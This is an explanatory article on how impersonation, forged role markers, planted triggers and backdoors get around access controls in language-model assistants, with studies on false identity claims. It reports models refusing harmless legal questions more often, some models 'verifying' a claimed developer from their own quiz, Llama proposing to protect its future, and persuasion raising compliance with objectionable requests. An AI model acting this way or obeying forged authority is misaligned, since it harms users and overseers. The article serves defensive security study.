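# Impersonation and trigger phrases as ways around access controls on AI systems

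## How an AI system decides who may do what

Access control is the rules and checks that determine who may use which functions, data or capabilities of a computer system. In most software, code performs these checks by comparing a password with a stored record, looking up what the account may do, and allowing or blocking the request. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep some of those checks but leave others to a model that reads text. What the model does for someone can depend on the claimed source of the text. An attacker can exploit this through impersonation, which means posing as someone with more rights or presenting text as coming from a source with more rights. Another way around access controls is a trigger, which is a word, phrase or event that makes a model switch to behaviour it doesn't otherwise show.

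Security engineers distinguish authentication from authorisation. Authentication establishes who someone is, using evidence that others cannot easily produce. Authorisation determines what an identified person or program may do. Either can fail while the other works. A system may identify a user correctly and still give them too much access, or it may apply a sensible rule to the wrong person.

Suppose a firm gives its staff an office assistant, a language model that can call programs known as tools. One tool opens personnel files, and another reads the firm's incoming mail and sends replies. An employee may see her own file, and her manager may see the files of everyone on the team. An outsider has no account and may see nothing. However, anyone can email the firm, and the assistant reads the inbox whenever a member of staff asks for a summary, so an outsider can get text to the assistant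 without talking to it directly.

### Four places to check access

The employee first logs in to her account with a password and perhaps a code from her phone, and the application opens a session in her name. This happens before the model produces any text, and the model may never receive the result. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, notes that a model reached through the API, the interface that developers' software uses, cannot determine whether any end user exists apart from the developer. The firm's application therefore has to carry the result of the login forward. It can write the person's name and job into the text that the model reads, or it can use the login in code to limit which files the tool will open. The choice matters because a verified fact placed in the text becomes one more sentence for the model to weigh against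 the others.

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. The firm's developer puts standing instructions in it, for example to discuss a personnel file only with the person it concerns or that person's manager. Each piece of text has a role, a label that sets how much authority it has. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules highest, then system messages (which only OpenAI can add), then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then defaults that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it.

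Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a looser arrangement. *Claude's Constitution* names three parties whose instructions count, in descending order of trust: Anthropic, the operator (here, the firm) and the user. It adds that this is "not a strict hierarchy", since users keep some entitlements that no operator can remove. Claude treats each party according to its role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator. Anthropic also wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. But an operator may tell Claude to trust what users say about their occupation. If the firm did that, a user's claim to be a manager would largely replace a login.

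Refusals and filters limit content. Models are trained to decline certain requests, and separate programs may screen inputs and outputs. OpenAI stresses in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec covers only the model, and that monitoring and policy enforcement are further layers of the product. In one of the Spec's examples, someone asks for a list of all of a company's employees with their home addresses, social security numbers and card details, and the model should decline.

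Checks of this kind depend mainly on what someone asks for, though the framing also matters. OpenAI wants its models to describe common shoplifting methods to someone who claims to run a shop, but to refuse requests for tips on getting away with shoplifting. It accepts that a thief could also use the description of methods. It is stricter about political persuasion. When a user describes his own age and family and asks the model to change his vote, the model should give general arguments and avoid tailoring them to him. Otherwise anyone could get propaganda aimed at a particular person by posing as that person. An impersonator gains nothing from a rule that gives every claimed identity the same answer. The office assistant cannot rely on such rules for most of its work, because a manager may have a good reason to see a home address that an outsider must not get.

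The last control is the set of permissions on tools. The model cannot open a file directly; it produces a request, called a tool call, and ordinary code carries it out. That code can check whether the account behind the session has a right to the file, and nothing anyone writes to the model will change the result. Many designs are weaker. If the tool runs under one powerful account for the whole firm, the only check on a request is the model's reading of the conversation (a version of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem). OpenAI wants agents to work within an agreed scope, in the spirit of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its task needs. The company suggests a structured record of allowed tools, a cutoff time and a maximum cost, which a platform can then enforce.

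Some coding agents use a second model at this point to review commands before they run. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a permission reviewer works. The reviewer reads the command and the conversation so far, approves actions that carry little risk or that the user clearly asked for, and blocks risky ones that nobody requested. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex can also open relevant files, while the one in Anthropic's Claude Code works from a transcript that leaves out the agent's own messages. Both infer from text what the user wanted, so they are a different kind of safeguard from a file permission, even though they act at the same point.

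### How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

The application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, but a language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A chat template is the set of formatting rules that turns the list into the sequence. For each message, it inserts an opening marker, the name of the role, the text and a closing marker. When the employee asks for a summary of her inbox, the sequence begins with the firm's instructions under the system label, followed by her question under the user label, the model's call to the mail tool under the assistant label, and the outsider's email under the tool label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence, which contains both the firm's rules and the outsider's words, as the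 model's entire universe.

The markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure rather than linguistic content. For security, if the outsider types the exact characters that developers use to write a marker, the software should convert them into several ordinary text tokens and never the reserved one, so that only the template can produce a real marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compares the danger that this design addresses to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

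When a conversation has genuine role markers, a model can identify the source of any passage by finding the most recent real special token and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues point out that even a two-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks in use today, could implement this simple rule. But ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn it. In ordinary conversations, a message's wording and layout almost always match its marker, so a model that relies on wording or layout will seem just as accurate until someone tries to fool it.

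Templates also differ across model families, which write the same role with entirely different sequences of special tokens (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026). *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which compares Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, reports that Gemma's template has no system role. A firm that built its assistant on that model would have to put its standing rules elsewhere, most likely in the same turn as the employee's words. Developer interfaces vary too. OpenAI's returns tool output as a separate item, whereas Anthropic's carries it in a labelled block inside a user message. He and colleagues still class that block as tool-level text.

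Whatever the format, the application, not the model, assigns the role. OpenAI even lets developers submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote. The application uses the role label to mark where text came from, so the label is reliable only if the application has tracked the source correctly. He and colleagues found that when one coding agent hands a task to another, text that began as tool output can arrive labelled as a message from the user.

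### What the instruction hierarchy should guarantee

Labels are of little use unless the model treats text differently depending on its label. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. The paper compared this to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, the mode with full control of the machine. In one example, an email assistant reads a message containing an instruction to forward all the user's mail, and does so.

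Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the sources of a model's instructions. System messages take precedence over user messages, and user messages over third-party content such as web pages and emails. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the higher-ranked ones. An instruction that opposes them or is unrelated to them is "misaligned", and the model should ignore it where possible and refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. In the office example, the employee's request for a summary in Spanish is aligned with the firm's instructions, while a line in the outsider's email asking for personnel files is misaligned with both the firm's instructions and the employee's request. Always ignoring lower-ranked text would be safer, but they rejected that option because it would badly damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

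Ideally, no text in a user message or a tool output can override a system-level rule. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets out this ideal and observes that real models can still give too much weight to the lower-priority request. OpenAI calls its Spec a target as well as a description, and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. Developers train models to follow the hierarchy, but training does not enforce it as strictly as an operating system enforces file permissions.

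Obeying the hierarchy perfectly would not be enough for the office assistant, because the hierarchy ranks channels and gives everyone who shares a channel the same rank. The employee and her manager both write in the user role, so the assistant can tell them apart only by using information from the account.

A user can also lend her authority to tool output that somebody else wrote, as the employee does when she asks the assistant to carry out the steps in an email from the personnel department. In a similar case in OpenAI's Spec, a user tells the assistant to follow security instructions on a company wiki page that an intruder has altered. The model should notice that the page now includes an instruction to disable two-factor authentication, and check with the user before doing anything. Text also gains a user's authority when the employee pastes the outsider's email into her own message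 without quotation marks. Under the Spec, the model should guess where the pasted part begins and treat it as a quotation. Both protections depend on the model's judgement about what the text contains.

### Naming, counting and sorting the attacks

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safety restrictions forbid. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. It is direct if the user types the text, as when an employee tries to talk a firm's assistant out of the firm's rule about files. It is indirect if the text is in material the model reads while working, such as an email from an outsider.

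Researchers do not agree on how to use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". For Wallace and colleagues, a jailbreak targets behaviour trained into the model and need not contradict anything in the prompt, while an injection subverts the design of the application. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) classifies jailbreaks under direct prompting attacks. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged role. Two studies that report results for "prompt injection" may therefore have tested different things.

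The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal, so the rate depends heavily on what that goal is. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page containing hidden instructions. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded a file of secrets to a remote server.

The rate at which a model carries out injected tasks can overstate its resistance to impersonation, because the model may refuse some of those tasks even when the real user asks. Edelman and colleagues corrected for this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 22.0% of the malicious tasks when they arrived as forged user messages inside tool output, and 34.8% of the same tasks when the user asked for them. The forged messages therefore got nearly two thirds of the compliance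 that real ones did. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, including ones that some products would filter out.

For the purpose of access control, it helps to sort attacks by what the attacker fakes or plants, and where.

| Attack | In the office |
|---|---|
| False claim about a person | The employee tells the assistant that she has just become head of personnel and needs a colleague's file. |
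| Imitation of a role | The outsider lays out part of an email so that it looks like a new message from the person using the assistant. |
| Trigger planted in the context | The outsider's email contains an instruction to send out a file the next time the employee writes "thanks". |
| Trigger planted in the weights | The outsider slipped examples into the model's training data months ago, and an email with a certain phrase now makes the assistant send any file. |

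When the employee falsely claims to have been promoted, her message is still correctly labeled as a user message, so tracking roles perfectly would not help a model tell whether the claim is true. Imitating a role, however, is an attempt to mislead the model about which role a message comes from, and a model that identified roles only by the genuine special tokens would not be fooled.

The instruction that waits for "thanks" is a delayed trigger. When the assistant acts on it, the latest message comes from a real user with a valid login, so the action may look like something the user wanted. A trigger in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is a backdoor. A phrase that may look meaningless is enough to activate it, so the prompt need not contain an instruction that a filter could find. An attacker needs more access to plant a backdoor. In NIST's taxonomy, backdoor poisoning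 requires control over the training data or the model, whereas indirect prompt injection requires only control over a resource that the model will read.

Attackers can combine these methods, as in an email that imitates the user's turn and claims to be from the manager. Even the strictest check on the file tool does not stop all of them. If the tool opens only what the logged-in person may see, the employee gains no extra access by inventing a promotion. But when the manager asks for a summary of the inbox, the outsider's emailed instruction runs in the manager's session and can reach the whole team's files.

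## Theory: what a message can prove about its sender

### The confused deputy

If the office assistant's file tool runs under one account for the whole firm, the assistant can open files that the person typing to it cannot. Security engineers met this problem long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file for its optional debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

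The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. According to Hardy, the compiler was acting on authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not indicate which one a request relied on. One possible fix was for the compiler to refuse every name in the system directory, but that would block people with a legitimate right to write there. Another was a list of forbidden files, which would need an update whenever Tymshare added a sensitive one. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

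Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so typing its name would have no effect. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a system free of confused deputy attacks.

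The assistant with the firm-wide account is in the same position as the compiler. Passing the employee's own rights along with each request would keep her out of colleagues' files, but it would not stop an outsider's email from affecting what the assistant does in the manager's session. The compiler's programmers could write code that always used the customer's capability for debugging output. A language model has no such fixed code. The file it requests depends on the manager's words and the outsider's, which it processes together, so the outsider can influence how it uses the manager's rights.

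### Why text alone cannot identify anyone

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) distinguishes a false claim of identity from the classical confused deputy because the model reaches a wrong conclusion about who someone is before any privileged operation takes place. Better judgement cannot rule out this mistake, for a simple reason.

Let f be any rule that takes the text of a message and returns the probability of granting the request. The sender is not an input to f, so the same text has the same chance whoever sends it. Suppose an attacker can send every string that an authorised user can. He can pick the string most likely to succeed, so he will get in at least as often as the authorised user does. A rule that always admits the authorised user therefore always admits the attacker, and the only way to keep the attacker out entirely is to refuse the authorised user every time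 as well. This holds however f works, so it applies to both a keyword filter and the most capable language model.

Asking questions does not help identify the manager if an attacker can give all the same answers. Abbas and Xu make this point about tests that a model writes for someone who claims to be its developer. Such a test gives no assurance if the answers are public, if the user can infer them or get them from another model, or if the model cannot check them. Even a correct answer shows only that the sender knows something that many other people may also know.

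The argument fails once the authorised user can send something the attacker cannot, usually because she has a secret. Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, treats authentication as a statistical test of whether a message came from the legitimate sender or an opponent. An earlier result by Simmons, restated in *Inner Bound for the Capacity Region of Noisy Channels* (2018), limits how well any such test can do. If sender and receiver share a secret key of k bits, an opponent's best chance of deceiving the receiver is at least 2^(−k/2). With a 40-bit key, this bound is about one in a million. With no key, the bound is 1, so the opponent can always succeed.

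To resist impersonation, a message must also carry enough information about the key to convince the receiver, as *Authentication Over Noisy Channels* (Lai et al., 2009) explains. But anyone who intercepts the message then learns something about the key. A password typed into a conversation is an extreme case, because anyone who reads the conversation can reuse it. Digital signatures avoid this. The user's device signs a fresh random number with a private key that never leaves the device, and the application checks the signature with a matching public key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying AI agents by signatures too.

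A channel that the attacker cannot use works as well as a secret. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) builds a theory of authentication on this idea. It treats a communication channel as a principal, meaning a party that can hold authority, and defines a relation in which one principal "speaks for" another. After the employee logs in, her session speaks for her, and the firm's software can treat a request through it as hers. The inbox does not speak for anyone in the firm, whatever name an email is signed with.

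### Acting on a claim that nobody can check

Proof is not always necessary. A shop assistant rarely asks for identification, and a language model may do more good than harm by believing most people. Suppose that helping a real manager is worth B, helping an impostor costs H, and refusing is worth nothing. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the assistant should accept only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H,

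which is the same as p > H / (B + H).

If disclosing a home address from a personnel file saves a real manager £10 of time but disclosing it to an impostor does £90 of harm, the requester's claim to be a manager must be at least 90% likely to be true to justify disclosure. For an office phone number, where the harm might be £1, anything above about 9% is enough. A model can therefore reasonably take people's word about their jobs when the information is nearly harmless.

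However, p depends on the policy. Suppose that real managers make 95 requests for addresses a month and impostors make five. The firm gains £500 by accepting them all. Impostors then learn that the claim works and send more requests. The table also shows the result if the firm instead requires everyone to use a login that costs £1 per request and stops every impostor.

| False claims a month (with 95 true ones) | Share of claims that are true | Accept every claim | Check every claim |
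|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.0% | +£500 | +£850 |
| 10 | 90.5% | +£50 | +£845 |
| 11 | 89.6% | −£40 | +£844 |
| 95 | 50.0% | −£7,600 | +£760 |

Six more false claims are enough to make a sensible policy lose money. Even before those claims, requiring a login is the better choice, because impostors cost an average of £4.50 per request and the login check costs £1.

Accepting only some of the claims doesn't solve the problem. If an attempt takes £1 worth of effort and a success earns the impostor £50, attempts are profitable on average whenever the assistant accepts more than 2% of them. To prevent that, the assistant would have to refuse at least 98% of the real managers who send the same text.

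Details in a message can raise p for a while. Suppose that 80% of real managers mention an internal project code and only 8% of impostors do. The code is ten times as likely to appear in a true claim as in a false one, so if half of all claims are true, a claim that includes it is about 91% likely to be true, just above the threshold. Once impostors learn to include the code as often as managers do, it is no longer evidence and p returns to 50%. So text can be useful evidence about a sender as long as attackers don't know what to write or don't bother to write it. But a firm that estimates p from a period when nobody was attacking will set it too high.

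### Why a role is easier to establish than a person

The indistinguishability argument doesn't apply to roles if the software handles special tokens properly, because an outsider cannot type the reserved token that opens a genuine user message. The model's input therefore contains reliable evidence of which channel each passage came through, even though it may contain none about who was typing.

Edelman and colleagues prove that their two-layer transformer can use this evidence. Each layer has one attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the text. The first layer records at each position whether the token just before it is a genuine start marker, an imitation made of ordinary text, or neither. The second layer gives position j the score

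κj + β(n + g + ηf)

and takes the role almost entirely from the position with the highest score. Here n is 1 if the token is a role word such as "user" or "tool", g is close to 1 if it follows a genuine marker, and f is close to 1 if it follows an imitation. The term κj favours later positions, and η sets how much imitations count.

With η at 0, the word "user" scores about 2β after a genuine marker and about β inside an email. Edelman and colleagues set β to 2κT, where T is the maximum length of the conversation. A later position in the text adds at most κT, which is too little to make up the difference. They prove that this network correctly identifies the preceding message's role in every conversation up to that length, even if an injection copies both the wording and the layout of a user message.

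If η is 1, the network treats an imitation marker as real and the attack succeeds. In conversations without imitations, f is always 0 and the two versions have the same internal states and scores, so ordinary training need not produce the safe one. Edelman and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. They do not claim that training would find them, but the large models they tested did misread roles.

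### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, in which a database runs typed text as a command, has a dependable remedy called the parameterised query. The application sends the structure of the command separately from the values, so the database never interprets a value as a command. Special tokens could mark a similar separation in a language model's input, but they may not be as dependable.

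The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve him. Developers can train the model to prioritise real instructions, or mark the CV as data, but the technology doesn't inherently distinguish between the two. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

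Edelman and colleagues' proof qualifies part of this argument. Special tokens do distinguish the CV from the recruiter's instructions, and a transformer can tell exactly which is which. However, the database's separation guarantees how it will process a value, while a role label only gives the model information. Even a model that read roles perfectly would still have a problem, because the CV is supposed to affect the score. The model has to let the candidate's account of his experience influence its answer while ignoring his instruction to approve him. That means telling the two apart by what the words mean, which a parameterised query never requires.

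David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A better design could remove the fault in Hardy's compiler, but David C wants developers to assume that someone will eventually confuse the model, and to limit what it can do when that happens. He is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. He favours limits in ordinary code, and endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under that rule, the office assistant would lose access to personnel files while it summarised an inbox containing an outsider's email, even when working for the manager. This would protect the files even if the model failed to recognise an attack, but the assistant could no longer answer an email and consult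 a file in the same step.

### Undetectable backdoors

So far the authorised user has had a secret that the attacker lacks. A backdoor can reverse this, giving the attacker a secret way to control the model's output that the model's owner cannot detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest provider to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The provider then charges applicants to tell them how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

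One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues can backdoor any classifier. The provider adds a check that runs alongside the original model and treats part of each input as a possible digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output. Only the provider has the private key needed to sign. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which is a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient test that only queries the backdoored model can distinguish it from the original. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. The construction doesn't try to hide the signature check from an auditor who reads the model's weights, so the auditor might spot it, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it without the key.

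Their other main construction is hard to detect even by inspecting the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the last. The provider uses the right algorithm and data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from one without the backdoor, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. But this backdoor is easy to copy. The provider activates it by adding the key to an input, so an observer who knows one example can activate it on any other input.

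Neither proof shows that anyone has hidden a backdoor in a commercial language model. The construction that remains undetectable on inspection covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive the further training that most networks undergo. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models and makes the backdoor undetectable on inspection and non-replicable. This requires a stronger cryptographic tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. It also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their finished networks too, which is not part of ordinary training.

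How an attacker installs a backdoor also affects whether a defender can learn what triggers it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the bad behaviour. If training on those examples installs the trigger rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this account. Attacker and defender both succeeded on a simple secret rule, and both did no better than chance on one designed to be hard to learn.

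The defender in this proof already has a representative set of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get. Even so, the result shows that an outsider who only slips labelled examples into the office assistant's training data cannot gain cryptographic protection. A supplier who controls the training code, the random numbers or the weights may be able to gain it, and the firm could not rule that out by testing the model it receives.

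## Experiments on false claims of identity and authority

The text of a message cannot prove who sent it, but language models with safety training can still change their behaviour in response to a claim of identity or permission that they cannot check against outside facts. Abbas and Xu credit a preprint by Kulkarni and Tawade, *Unverifiable Identity Claims as a Structural Vulnerability in LLMs* (2026), with describing this as the authorisation verification gap. In experiments, models have variously ignored false claims, done more for the person making them, and done less.

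### Tests that a model sets for its own user

Abbas and Xu studied what happens after a model declines to accept a claim of identity. In conversations with four commercial chatbots, a user first said he had been on the team that developed the model and asked whether it could verify this from the conversation alone. When the model replied that it could not, he asked it to write ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. He then answered them and asked for one of three verdicts: verified, not verified or cannot verify. Abbas and Xu prepared the answers outside the model under test, using detailed engineering explanations and public documentation about that family of models. The model never received a staff record, a login or a digital signature.

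The four chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5. Abbas and Xu also ran a longer version of the procedure with Llama 3.2 on a Windows computer. All five models rejected the bare claim. The four chatbots gave much the same reason, that a statement in a conversation is not authenticated evidence.

The models diverged when the user asked for a test. Claude refused to write one because it had nothing authoritative to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but explained that the answers could show only knowledge, and it concluded "cannot verify". Qwen and Mistral wrote questions about matters such as training data, internal tools and how their development teams were organised, marked the answers, and declared the user verified. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond ordinary public knowledge, welcomed the user back as a member of the original team, and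 offered to help with the code. Llama never used the word "verified", but it concluded that the user was its original developer and proposed that they work together to protect its future.

Abbas and Xu call a test of this kind a "model-issued pseudo-credential", and they call the mistaken acceptance that follows "conversational false authentication". The test is worse than a password, although both rely on knowledge. A system checking a password has a record of the right answer, and the password's owner has kept that answer secret. Qwen and Mistral had no such record, so they could judge only whether an answer sounded like something an insider would write. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and proprietary evaluation metrics, but could not check whether the replies were true.

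The same model also chose the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and gave the verdict, so nothing outside the conversation could correct it. Harder questions would not help, because an impostor who could give the same answers as a developer would still pass.

Abbas and Xu then asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verdict had changed anything, including how much technical detail they would give, what they would refuse, which tools they could use and whether they would reveal non-public information. Both answered that it had not. Abbas and Xu take this to mean that a model's reasoning about identity can fail while separate authorisation controls hold. The most likely explanation is that the models had little to grant, since the chat product's software decides what an account can reach and there is no sign that either model had instructions to give developers more.

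This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because it consists of what the models said about themselves, and a model can be wrong about how it would behave. Abbas and Xu do not report making the same sensitive request before and after the verdict. They did ask Llama for server names, internal addresses and passwords for other services, and it refused even after it had accepted the user as its developer. But Llama probably had no such secrets to give. It claimed to see its own settings and the infrastructure it ran on, yet described Linux servers in the cloud while it was running on the Windows machine.

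The mistake becomes dangerous if an application stores it. Suppose the office assistant writes a summary of each conversation for later use, and one summary records the user as a verified developer. A later step could treat that note as fact and choose its tools accordingly. Abbas and Xu did not observe this. They recommend that every stored identity include who issued it and when it expires, and that no text from a model be able to create or upgrade the record.

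The experiment shows that self-issued authentication can happen, but gives little evidence of how often. Abbas and Xu report one outcome for each model and no success rates, so three acceptances out of five should not be read as a 60% success rate. Claude's refusal also ended its conversation before it marked any answers, so the experiment does not show how it would have judged good ones.

### Claims that change how often a model refuses

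Replies from Qwen and Mistral stated that the models would give a supposed developer no more help than anyone else, but some other models have given a supposed lawyer less. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four small open-weight models of the kind that a court or law firm might run on its own computers to keep case files confidential: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3 8B and Apertus 8B.

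The study's 1,000 questions came from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but are not, with 200 from each of five categories, including violence and illegal activity. Each model answered every English question in four versions. One version was the question alone. The other three began with a sentence that presented the user as a defence lawyer, presented the user as legal counsel at a national supreme court, or used a known jailbreak to tell the model that its restrictions no longer applied. The supreme court wording was adapted from prompts in use at a real court. A second model and a list of typical refusal phrases identified the refusals.

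The lawyer's introduction raised the refusal rate from 7.2% to 11.1% for Llama, from 10.7% to 15.2% for Gemma and from 5.6% to 14.3% for Apertus. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after either legal introduction than after the jailbreak. Llama refused far more often after the jailbreak, at 27.5% of the questions. Kucherenko and colleagues also translated the questions into French and German, and tested only the supreme court claim in those languages. The table shows the share of questions that each model refused without that claim and with it.

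| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% → 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The increases for Llama, Gemma and Apertus are statistically significant in all three languages, while Qwen hardly refused anything. Kucherenko and colleagues describe the overall effect as a 2- to 20-fold increase. Across all the English questions, though, the two legal claims multiplied refusals by between 1.4 and 2.6 in Llama, Gemma and Apertus. The largest multiple in the table is for Apertus in French, which started from a very low refusal rate.

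They also conclude that the claim has a much weaker effect in German than in French, but this is true of Apertus and not of Llama, whose refusals rose more in German. They checked by hand that Apertus's German replies were real answers and not refusals that the detector had missed.

The pattern changed again when Kucherenko and colleagues had the models extract the key information, in each language, from 1,652 paragraphs of 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. With the supreme court claim, Llama's refusals rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English. In German, where the same claim had changed its refusals most on the OR-Bench questions, they rose only from 25.6% to 28.5%. Apertus's refusals again changed most in French, from 1.1% to 19.3%, and Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing. The effect of language therefore depends on the model and the material, so a court could not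 assume that a model that works well in one of its languages will work well in another.

Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that harmless questions about crime lie close to the point where a model refuses, so that adding a claim of legal authority is enough to make it refuse some of them. They do not claim to know the mechanism. One possibility is that mentioning a client or an official case makes a question about violence seem to concern a real crime. When they tested reworded introductions on one category, refusals stayed well above the level with no introduction. But they did not test a sentence of similar length that claimed no legal role, so they cannot tell whether the increase came from the speaker's claimed authority, the legal setting or simply the extra sentence.

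Every request in this experiment was harmless, so every refusal was a mistake. The results show that an honest lawyer may be refused harmless help more often if she says who she is, but not whether someone posing as a lawyer could get something harmful. The effect may extend beyond law. Kucherenko and colleagues cite a cybersecurity study by Campbell and colleagues (2026) in which explicit authorisation also made models refuse more.

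An earlier experiment on requests that a model is supposed to decline found the opposite. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried seven persuasion techniques from social psychology on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 28,000 conversations. The requests were to insult the user and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The researchers expected appeals to authority to work because a model's training text contains many passages in which people follow someone with a title or credentials.

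In the authority version, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had assured him that the model would help. In the comparison version, the assurance came from an unknown man with no knowledge of AI. Each version ran 1,000 times for each request. Naming the famous developer raised compliance from 31.9% to 72.4% for the insult request and from 4.7% to 95.2% for the lidocaine request. The user claimed to have the developer's backing rather than to be the developer, much as an employee might tell the office assistant that the head of personnel had already approved her request.

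The lidocaine result may overstate the effect of the developer's fame. The comparison version described the unknown man as ignorant of AI, and his lack of standing may have given the model a reason to refuse. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Meincke and colleagues wrote a separate comparison version for each of the seven techniques, and compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across these versions before any persuasion. When they added other insults and drugs, the average effect of persuasion fell from about 39 percentage points to 28.

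The effect was in the same direction but weaker in newer models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. The requests were for help making six regulated substances. Across all seven techniques, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Authority alone raised it from 25% to 35%. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them, but this did not make them consistently resistant.

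The authority in this version was openly fictional. In Meincke and colleagues' example, the prompt casts the model as a chemistry student and has either Marie Curie or a stranger ask the question. A similar scene in which the student's sister asks had a larger effect, raising compliance from 23% to 45%. This suggests that a personal relationship can be as useful to an impersonator as a title, although Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the techniques because the results depend on how they worded each one. They also chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so the figures describe borderline requests. The requests and prompts changed along with the models, so the smaller effect does not cleanly measure how much models have improved.

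### Believing a source is not granting a permission

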